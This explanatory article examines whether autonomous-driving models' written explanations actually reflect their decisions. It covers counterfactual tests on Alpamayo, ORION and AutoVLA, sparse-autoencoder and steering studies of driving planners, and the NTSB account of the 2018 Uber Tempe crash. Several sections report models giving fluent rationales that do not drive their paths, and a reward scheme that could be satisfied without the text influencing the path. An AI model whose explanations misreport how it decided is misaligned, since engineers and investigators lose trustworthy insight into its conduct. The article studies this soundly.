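A captioner is a separate model that describes a decision after the driving network has made it. An early source of training data was BDD-X, a small 2018 dataset of people's written explanations of what drivers were doing in recorded videos. Wayve's Lingo-1 learned from similar commentary. Models trained this way learn how people talk about driving. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Hint-AD* that such explanations are only "declarative", because nothing ties them to the driving system's intermediate outputs, and they propose aligning the explanations with those outputs. An explanation that mentions a cyclist would then at least refer to one the car had detected, although the planner might not have used the detection.

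In the second design, one model produces both the text and the trajectory from the same internal features. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the trajectory may not depend on the text at all, so a coherent explanation may be a rationalisation. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that Wayve's Lingo-2 can output both commentary and a trajectory, but that alone doesn't establish whether the commentary affects the trajectory.

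In the third design, the model writes its reasoning first and then produces a trajectory that can depend on it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in 2024, writes a four-part rationale before its trajectory. EMMA also writes the trajectory's coordinates as ordinary text, according to Georgia Tech's lecture slides *L20 EMMA*. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the rationale can influence the coordinates.

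Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write this design as two steps:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

Here x is everything the model receives, including the camera images, c is the reasoning it writes, and a is the trajectory. If the model produced the text and trajectory separately from shared features, the second step would be p(a | x). In the reason-first design, the second step is p(a | x, c), so the trajectory can depend on the reasoning. It doesn't have to, because x is still an input and the model can compute the trajectory from the images alone.

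### How Alpamayo learned to give reasons

Nvidia's Alpamayo is the reason-first model that outsiders have examined most, because Nvidia released its weights. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first version, describes a vision-language model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation. A smaller network then turns random numbers, in a few steps, into accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds. It uses the vision-language model's stored results for the images, the motion and the written reasoning. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to write the text.

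Nvidia had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and it used 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons for the driving decision to teach the model to reason. Its researchers had found that some earlier datasets gave irrelevant reasons, such as "sunny weather". Others cited events that had not happened yet, because the labellers had watched the whole clip. Nvidia's labellers therefore first saw only the two seconds before a decision and marked anything that might affect it. They then saw the next six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list and wrote an explanation using only the things they had marked. AI models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels by a similar procedure, and people verified roughly a tenth.

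The scheme has a category for the situation on our street, where a driver prepares to go round an obstacle while traffic is in the way. But a label records the reason an observer inferred, and the human driver behind the van may have been waiting for the oncoming car or looking at a phone. Under the guidelines, labellers should also prefer the most immediate cause, so a car queuing at a red light is labelled as stopping for the car in front rather than for the light. A model trained on these labels learns to give reasons in that form, regardless of what its own path depends on.

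After this training, the text and the path still disagreed often. In one case, the text described the car accelerating after a stop, but the planned path stopped halfway and never moved on. Nvidia added reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several outputs for each scene and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. For one part of the score, a large reasoning model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. Another part was 1 if the text and path agreed and 0 otherwise. To compute it, software converted the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended action from the text and compared the two by fixed rules. A third part rewarded smooth paths that stayed close to the human driver's and avoided collisions.

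The published results are for a small version with half a billion weights. Each row adds one reward to those above it.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and path (0–1) | Distance from human path (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| With reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
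| With reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the explanations but made them match the driving less closely. A team that judged the explanations just by reading them would have counted this change as progress.

The agreement reward corrects the mismatch, but it checks only the manoeuvre. "Slow down for the cyclist" and "slow down for the van" get the same reward if the car slows down. The grader compares the reason with the label, but the label again doesn't depend on what the network responded to. The model could also get the maximum reward by working out the manoeuvre from the images and producing a text and a path that both fit it, without either influencing the other.

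Learning to reason did seem to improve the driving. On difficult recordings, the best of six predicted paths was 0.87 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained to output paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the reasoning version left the road in 11% and the other in 17%. The difference in close encounters, which Nvidia claims is a 25% reduction, could easily be chance, because the rates were 3% and 4%, with margins of two and three percentage points.

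Better driving is not evidence that a model's explanations are true. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. Training a model to write about cyclists could improve the features its planner uses even if the path never depends on what the model writes. Yu and colleagues summarise Gammelli and Pavone's human evaluation of Alpamayo models as showing that reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

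### Rewriting the reasons

Researchers can test whether the path depends on the text by keeping the images fixed, replacing the text and letting the model finish the path. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber did this in the CARLA driving simulator with two Alpamayo models and ORION, a research system that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans. *ORION* (2025) claims that the system's path follows its reasoning, "demonstrating the surprising interpretability of our method".

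As a control, the Uber team first put each model's own text back in, and the path did not change. They then took text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it when the road was empty. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds in 82% of cases, by 0.44 metres on average. The effect did not depend on the text's meaning, since shuffling the same words into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.43 metres and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

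Alpamayo 1.5, the newer Nvidia model, did respond to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, repeated text about a car ahead had left the model 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On a suburban route, it kept getting stuck while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it never finished in four attempts. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

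CARLA's images look unlike the real driving on which Nvidia trained Alpamayo, which probably reduced their influence on the path. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. Alpamayo-R1 reacted three to five times less strongly than its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The released R1 had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so that training may have increased the text's influence, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

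Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real streets. A path can shift slightly when the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_edited, a) − D(a_paraphrased, a)

Here, a is the path planned with the model's own text, and D is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. All distances in the table are in metres. They are best compared within each column, because the models plan in different ways and the recordings differ.

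| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision as a wrong one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

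AutoVLA, another research model, depended more on having some text than on what the text meant. All three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, but the comparison is a severe one, because a model with no view of the road has lost far more information than a model given one wrong sentence.

Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning altogether moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. The images apparently determine most decisions by themselves, and the text usually restates those decisions. Incorrect text can still change the path, however. In the van scene, an engineer might find that inserting "the road is clear" makes the car pull out, but that deleting "wait for the cyclist" changes nothing. The text would then be able to influence the car, even though the decision it explains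 did not depend on it.

In a third test, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory rationales in *CausalDriveBench*, and its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so the results from hundreds of real recordings deserve more weight. The conflicting results do show that a single demonstration could be misleading, whatever its outcome.

It is also unclear how much a developer should want the text to influence the path. If the text always controlled the path, the car would stop for an invented speed bump and could kill a pedestrian the text had left out. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The influence of the text depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was. A planner is safer if it follows its camera input over a false sentence, but this independence also makes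 its sentences poorer explanations of its driving.

### When words and path agree anyway

A simpler check compares the manoeuvre in the text with the one in the path, without changing anything. On one set of recordings, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text specified left or right. But on the same recordings, inserting a decision from another scene moved its path by only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same images and driving instructions.

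ORION shows the same pattern. In the Uber tests, its path matched the speed change in its text more often than Alpamayo's did, although the meaning of the text had no effect on ORION's path. Ranking the two models by agreement alone would therefore wrongly rate ORION as more faithful.

On the left-or-right check, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The low score may partly reflect how the side was measured. Manalu and colleagues judged it by where the path ended, but many of Alpamayo's statements describe small movements within a lane, such as nudging right to clear a truck. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right and still end up well to the left of where it started.

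Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking paths against the lanes on the map. They examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 from a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They first judged each text without looking at the path, and found a third unreliable. Most of these cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. The path matched 74 of the 100 reliable texts, so about half of all the outputs had a sound explanation that the car also followed. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the proportion in ordinary driving is probably higher. The text was most reliable for routine driving, including 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but it was reliable in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 10 accelerations to overtake. Our car's trip round the van is closer to these less reliable cases.

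Editing the camera images tests whether a model's stated reason comes from the scene. Manalu and colleagues took objects that Alpamayo and AutoVLA had named as reasons, erased them from every camera view along with their shadows and reflections, and reran the models. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the missing objects, which is good evidence that the models had been describing what was in the images. The paths did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

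Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without various inputs. The models' planning could remain strong without images or generated reasoning, but it got worse without the background information they received as text. Like the planner that scored well with blank cameras, such a model could output a sensible path and a fluent account of the street while barely using the images.

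Correct answers don't prove understanding either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about causes in recorded scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. ORION answered 57% correctly, when guessing would give 46%, but AI graders gave its reasoning only 0.19 out of 2. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy of the planned path (r = −0.1). With so few models, the correlation is a rough estimate. It also compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any one model's explanation matches its own decision.

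### Text in Waymo's and Tesla's cars

No outsider can run these tests on a commercial system, so the only public evidence is the companies' own statements. Waymo says its vision-language model gives the rest of the system "high-level semantic 'hints'", for example when a police officer directs traffic by hand at the scene of a collision. The model therefore affects the driving, but Waymo does not say whether the hints are words.

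The planner may not use the written rationales. Tsui's slide lists "rationales & text tokens" separately from the model's embeddings, which could carry a hint about the officer's gesture without any written sentence. If the planner receives only embeddings, a written rationale would be a by-product of shared features. If it also receives the text, Waymo's system would be closer to EMMA and Alpamayo. Waymo could test how much the text matters by replacing it and checking whether the trajectory changes, as Uber's researchers did.

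The text that Tesla's network produces seems to be mainly for debugging. If every output except the controls is auxiliary, as Elluswamy said, the network's answers to engineers' questions don't affect the driving. Some doubt remains because version 14 of the software includes a small language reasoning model, and he did not explain its role on the road.

### What the text is good for

Even an unfaithful explanation has practical advantages, because engineers can search it and read it without special tools. A company with a million recorded drives could find every trip on which the text mentioned a cyclist and an overtaking manoeuvre, but it could not search a list of unlabelled numbers this way. Nvidia's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) goes further and claims that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations improve safety auditing.

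Searching the model's explanations for cyclists finds only the drives on which the model mentioned one. The search will miss drives where the model overlooked a cyclist, which may be the ones engineers most need to see, and it will return some where the cyclist played no part in the decision. This is a serious problem if engineers assume the text gives the cause of what the car did. It matters less if they use the text to find recordings worth studying, then erase the cyclist from the recording and run the planner again.

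A monitor in the car could also treat a mismatch between text and path as a warning, even if nobody knew whether the text had influenced the path. Among the 100 reliable texts that Yu and colleagues studied, 27% of the paths that departed from the text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed it. The best version of their monitor gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane. Its score for detecting mismatches, which accounts for both missed mismatches and false alarms, was between 0.65 and 0.82 out of 1, depending on the language model. False alarms were common, and two of the nine unsafe paths matched their text. For example, if the text is "pass the van" and the car passes it too closely, the path still matches the text and would not trigger the alarm.

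Developers can also try to make the text more faithful to the decision. Gammelli and Pavone trained a planner specifically for this. They report faithfulness 18% higher than with training on path accuracy alone, but only 4% higher than with existing methods of aligning text and action.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that a faster model may keep the better driving that came from learning to reason but lose the link between reasons and actions. In Alpamayo-R1, leaving out the text would cut the time for each plan from 99 milliseconds to 29. If a developer left it out, the car would have no written reasoning from the moment it stopped behind the van, and an engineer who wanted an explanation would need a captioner to write one afterwards.

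## Looking for meaningful features inside the network

Engineers who don't trust a model's written reasons can look at the numbers the network computed before its decision. A layer of a driving network might produce a few hundred of them for each moment, one from each unit, or neuron. If one neuron were active only for cyclists and another only for stopped vans, an engineer could replay the van scene and see which of the two the network had detected.

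A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more features of the world than they have neurons. They can do this by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A hypothetical layer with only two neurons could represent three features by using the values (1, 0) for a cyclist, (−0.5, 0.87) for a stopped van and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wet road. An engineer who sees −0.5 on the first neuron can't tell whether there is a van or a wet road. Both values together usually show which features are present. For example, a cyclist and a van add up to (0.5, 0.87), which no other pair produces. But if all three are present, the values add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty, dry street. The scheme works only when few features are present at once, and the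 main method for undoing superposition relies on the same condition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

That method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use this version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)), x̂ = W_dec z

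Here x is the list of activations, after some rescaling. The encoder W_enc is a table of weights that turns x into a score for each candidate feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder W_dec is a second table, which holds a direction for each feature. Multiplying each active feature's direction by its score and adding the results gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both tables to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over a large set of recorded activations, while the driving network stays fixed.

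In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three features and k = 2 could find the three directions without labelled examples of vans, but it would not name them. People usually name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. If those scenes all show delivery vans stopped at the kerb, the feature might respond to vans, to kerbs or to the need to steer left.

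### Probes, steering and patching

The probes mentioned earlier work in the opposite direction, starting from a concept that a person has chosen. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise that concept from a layer's activations alone. If it succeeds on new scenes, the layer contains the information. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five small vision-language models, using simulated street images that differed in one detail. The probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50. They did badly on direction of travel, and from 20 metres away could hardly distinguish a bicycle moving left from one moving right. The results were much the same for a model tuned for driving.

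When one of these models answers a question wrongly, a probe can help locate the fault. Suppose a model misidentifies which of a truck's indicators is flashing. If a probe can't find the correct answer in the model's activations, the information was probably lost before that point, which Theodoridis and colleagues call a perceptual failure. If the probe can find it, the model had the information but failed to use it, which they call a cognitive failure. They expect the two to need different remedies. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

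Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. Researchers replace the activations x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and then run the rest of the network. Using their probes' directions this way, Theodoridis and colleagues could remove a pedestrian from a model's description of a street. They report that the rest of the description remained accurate, but in one of their printed examples a stop sign also became a yield sign, which suggests that a direction may encode more than the feature it is named after.

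In activation patching, researchers take real activations from one input, instead of applying an artificial push, insert them while the network processes another input, and measure how the output changes. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) explains that this is needed in addition to probing because a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. It describes earlier work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, where probes found the best move several turns ahead in the network's activations, and interventions then showed that its choice of move depended on that information in some positions. For the van scene, engineers could take one feature's value from a recording with an empty opposite lane, insert it into the recording with the cyclist, and see whether the car pulls out.

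### A one-camera planner at Purdue

Gagvani and colleagues, at Purdue University, applied these methods to a small planner they built. It receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route command to go straight, left or right. The command and the motion set the starting values of a list of 384 numbers, called the query. Four layers then add information from the image to the query, and the planner uses the result to generate and score 50 candidate trajectories.

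The team trained the planner on 250,000 samples from the Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo publishes for research, and used none of Waymo's driving software. Over five seconds, the planner's paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, slightly closer than those of three comparable research planners (1.48 to 1.50 metres).

The SAE for the final query had 384 features, and at most 24 could be active at once. Gagvani and colleagues kept the 258 features that were active in between 0.5% and 50% of scenes and grouped those that tended to be active together into four clusters, which contained 161 features in all. The scenes that activated them most strongly showed slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, slow left turns and slow right turns. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active cluster, they recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy overall,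 but only 86.4% for right turns.

The route command is one of the planner's inputs and goes straight into the query, so recovering it shows only that the query still contains the command four layers later. The planner need not have inferred from the street where the car should go. The same limit applies to speed, which the planner could take from the car's past motion.

The rule for naming the clusters also limited what the team could find. Each name combined the most common route command with whether the car was faster or slower than average. A cluster that responded mainly to red lights would have been named "slow, straight". Part of the first cluster may respond to red lights, since its typical scenes show a car that has stopped or is barely moving.

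To find out how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 camera images through the planner, each with all three route commands and with two invented histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres a second. They divided the variation in the features among the inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3%. A further 18.5% came from interactions, in which the image's effect depended on the command, the past motion or both. The remaining two-thirds came from the command and the past motion alone.

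So the planner was using its camera, but most of the change in this layer came from information it received as numbers. The exact shares depend on the test's design. Switching between a stationary car and a moving one is a large change, and a pair of histories that were more alike would probably have left a bigger share for the image. Developers would still want to know this proportion for their own systems, because some planners scored well with blank cameras.

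### Red lights, stop signs and single features

The Purdue team also edited the images without changing the command or past motion. A vision-language model proposed edits that suited each scene, and an image generator made them. In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign to another scene changed a different set of features and shortened the path. Some edits went wrong. In one, the generator warped the street and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign, so any change in the features could have come from the missing cars.

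If the features that respond to a red light are the ones that make the car brake, amplifying them should cause braking even when there is no red light. The researchers tested this by amplifying one feature at a time. For edits that should make the car stop, the feature's effect on braking had the same sign as its response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so a feature's response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. An engineer could therefore infer very little about whether a feature makes the car brake from its response to a red light.

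Some individual features had much clearer effects. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes the team tested, and more amplification generally meant more braking. It was the best of 340 candidates, so it isn't typical. It belongs to the cluster for fast driving on straight roads, so someone who named it from its cluster would have called it something like "open road" and wouldn't have expected it to increase braking. For curvature, whether a feature tended to be active on more or less curved paths correctly predicted the direction of its effect for only 40% of features, which is worse than chance.

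The last experiment used the features to improve the planner. A small added network, the adapter, received the SAE features, each candidate trajectory and its original score, and learned to correct the score. With the corrected scores, the planner selected paths that were on average 3.44% closer to the human driver's, a difference of about 5 centimetres.

Most of this gain did not depend on the SAE. An adapter that received the raw query achieved 2.74%, and one with an encoder of the same size, trained from scratch along with the adapter, achieved 2.86%. The SAE's contribution was therefore under one percentage point, or roughly a centimetre. The result is also weak evidence of human understanding, because the adapter used all the features at once and nobody had to know what any of them meant.

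### From features to scores at AUMOVIO

Motzkus and Bernhard also trained SAEs on the two research planners for which they made the heat maps described earlier. Motzkus works at AUMOVIO, a German supplier of car electronics. In their paper, published in July 2026, they claim the first structured and generalised approach to interpreting the decisions of end-to-end driving models. Gagvani and colleagues, who published later, in October, and do not cite that paper, believe they were the first to apply SAEs to such models. The two teams seem to have worked independently, which makes their points of agreement more useful.

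Motzkus and Bernhard put the SAE just before the module that scores candidate trajectories. At this point, the planner has a separate list of numbers for each candidate, so the features for waiting behind the van can differ from those for passing it. Because GTRS gives separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and other aims, the researchers could examine which features affect which score.

Testing every feature on every score by brute force would take too long, so they did it in stages. First, they used gradients to estimate each feature's influence, multiplying the gradient of a score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Then they took the features with the largest estimates and patched them one at a time, replacing the feature's value with its average and recalculating the score. The influence of feature i on score f is

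Iᵢ = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

where z is the full list of feature values. Finally, they discarded any link that was weak compared with the strongest one for the same score. What remains is a map of which features matter for which scores.

The map linked a group of features that respond to a car ahead with every score. Some of these links make sense, since a car in front limits progress and may be a reason to change lanes. When the researchers examined candidate paths that would hit the car in front, the features influenced the collision scores much more strongly, as they should. But the features also influenced the traffic-light score, which is the shortcut described earlier. Motzkus and Bernhard built this map from only the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly, so it may not hold for ordinary traffic.

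They also show why it matters to distinguish how active a feature is from how the network uses it. In one scene, a feature that they associate with yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, although the car was going straight. The feature counted against the chosen path, but an engineer who looked only at the most active features might have concluded that the markings were a reason for driving straight.

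### Switching off three features

Switching features off produced the most practical result. Feature 177 negatively influenced several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and reran GTRS on the NAVSIM benchmark. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | With SAE | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
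| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping clear of imminent collisions | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without retraining, the edited version also scored about 13% higher than the original planner, which had no SAE and scored 0.524. The paper's introduction also lists traffic-light compliance among the gains, but that score barely changed and had almost no room to improve.

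Motzkus and Bernhard found the three features by their effect on the scores and don't say what they represent. The fall in progress suggests that the repair made the planner more cautious and led it to choose slower paths in its lane over fast, risky ones. Behind our van, such a planner might be less likely to pull out in front of the cyclist, but more likely to stay put when the road is clear.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right features. Inserting an SAE changes the planner even before any feature is switched off, because the SAE passes on an inexact copy of the activations. The one used here preserved 99.5% of the variation in the activations, yet inserting it lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496. A version with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552, although its copy was slightly less accurate, and one with 128 features lowered it to 0.418.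 Since small disturbances can move the score this much, switching off the three features could have raised it by chance. Switching off other sets of three equally influential features would show how unusual the result is. The paper doesn't report whether the team chose the three features on different scenes from those used for the final score, which also affects how far to trust the result.

### Forecasting models and robot arms

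The same methods give cleaner results on models with simpler tasks. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that forecast the movements of road users from their recent positions, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They computed a "speed" direction from the differences between the activations for fast and slow road users. Adding this direction raised the forecast speed, and subtracting it lowered the speed. After they refined the direction with an SAE, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the control setting, so a setting of −50 reduced the speed by roughly 50%.

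Refining the direction with the SAE helped only slightly, and the choice of dataset mattered far more. On the Waymo data, a probe identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy, and the model's response to steering along the direction was close to proportional (R² = 0.97). On Argoverse 2, the probe's accuracy was 75.3% and R² was only 0.28. A direction that works well on one set of roads may therefore control the model poorly on another.

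Taş and Wagner also measured the angles between their directions. The speed direction was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration direction and 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction. Refinement with the SAE made the angles even smaller. Taş and Wagner consider this natural because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. It also means that anyone who increases "speed" increases "vehicle" almost as much, so the choice of label is largely up to the researcher.

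Newer robots provide a closer comparison with Alpamayo and similar driving models, because they also run on vision-language-action models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) returned to studying single neurons rather than use SAEs, which need a lot of training data. They interpreted each neuron by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that its output favoured most. Many neurons had a recognisable theme, even after the model had been trained to output only robot movements. In a simulator, activating a group of neurons associated with "fast" made the robot's hand move about 28% further on average than activating a "slow" group did. Single neurons can therefore sometimes be interpreted, at least in a model that began by learning language. This method can't label neurons in the Purdue planner, because that model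 has no vocabulary.

Gagvani and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on robot models and found single features that could steer the robot's path. Existing probes for such models mostly test whether a model represents a quantity's current value, such as the distance to the cyclist. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues for also using a harder test, which is whether the activations and a planned action are together enough to predict the quantity's future value. For our car, that would be the distance to the cyclist in three seconds if the car pulled out, which a planner needs in order to choose an action.

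### Would this work on a company's car?

The driving planners in these studies are small, and their tests are limited. Gagvani and colleagues used a single camera and compared plans only with recordings, so nobody has seen how their planner drives with an amplified feature when its actions affect what happens next. NAVSIM simulates a plan for a few seconds, but the other road users don't react to it. A commercial system has many cameras, often radar and lidar, and far more activations to analyse.

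Features for rare events are likely to be especially hard to find. The Purdue team left out 125 of its 384 features because each was active in fewer than one scene in 200, too seldom for reliable statistics. That cutoff is sensible for finding broad patterns, but a burning vehicle or a child running out from behind a van is much rarer. If the network has a feature for such an event, the SAE may not have learned it, and if it did, the analysis probably discarded it.

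Even a good set of features takes work to interpret. The AUMOVIO SAE allows 64 of its 256 features to be active for each candidate path, which is hardly sparse, and Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible. An engineer replaying the van scene would see dozens of active features, only some with plausible names, and would still have to patch the likely ones to find out which had kept the car waiting. This would be quicker than searching the raw activations. It might also suggest a cause that nobody had thought of, such as the van's open door, which CW-Net could not do because its list of concepts is fixed.

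There is little public evidence that developers use these methods on the cars they deploy. The accounts from Waymo and Tesla described earlier don't mention SAEs, activation patching or steering of internal features, and no report of Wayve using them is readily available. Companies may do such work without publishing it, since they have the weights and recordings it requires. AUMOVIO's interest shows that the idea has reached the industry, but Motzkus and Bernhard tested it on published research planners. The closest example from a robotaxi developer is the closed-course trial of CW-Net at Motional.

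## Reconstructing incidents from logs and simulation

After a crash, investigators need to explain one particular decision, mainly from the car's own recordings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on camera video and detailed recordings of the car's speed, the paths its software predicted for the pedestrian, and the actions the software planned and carried out. The car's standard Volvo control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data.

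### Replaying a log and changing one thing

Suppose our car pulled out too early to pass the van and hit the cyclist. Engineers would usually begin with playback, stepping through the log to see what the software detected, forecast and planned at each moment. Playback shows only the values the car saved at the time.

In log replay, engineers run the driving software again on the recorded sensor data. They can examine values that the car did not save, such as embeddings, or repeat the run with a cyclist erased. They need the exact software and map versions that the car used. Even then, the results can differ slightly, because the timing of calculations on a busy computer varies from run to run.

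Log replay is an open-loop test, so once a change would make the car move differently, a simulator has to supply the rest, one small time step after another:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ), with aₜ = π(o(sₜ))

Here sₜ is the position and speed of everything in the scene, o(sₜ) is what the car's sensors would detect, π is the driving software, aₜ is what the car does, and bₜ is what everyone else does. The function f computes where they all end up.

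The simulated outcome can diverge from the real one because o, f and bₜ are all approximations, and each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors grow. Other people's behaviour is the hardest to approximate. If engineers keep the cyclist's recorded movements, a cyclist who swerved because the car pulled out will still swerve when the simulated car stays behind the van. If they use a model of how cyclists behave, the result depends on a guess about what this cyclist would have done. Engineers can check the simulation by running the original software in it first. If the simulated car doesn't hit the cyclist, a safe result for the new software is only weak evidence that it would have prevented the real collision.

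### Uber in Tempe: a fault in the written rules

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A self-driving Uber car with an operator behind the wheel was approaching at about 44 mph. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
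|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

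The changes mattered because Uber's prediction software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The software also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but until 1.2 seconds before impact the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the adjacent lane.

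Another rule suppressed braking for one second after the software recognised the emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The NTSB reports that Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

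A rough calculation suggests that the bad forecasts mattered more than the one-second delay. The software could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s², so it needed more than a second to reach full braking. With those limits, the car would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay. To avoid her, it needed either a correct forecast a few seconds earlier or much harder braking.

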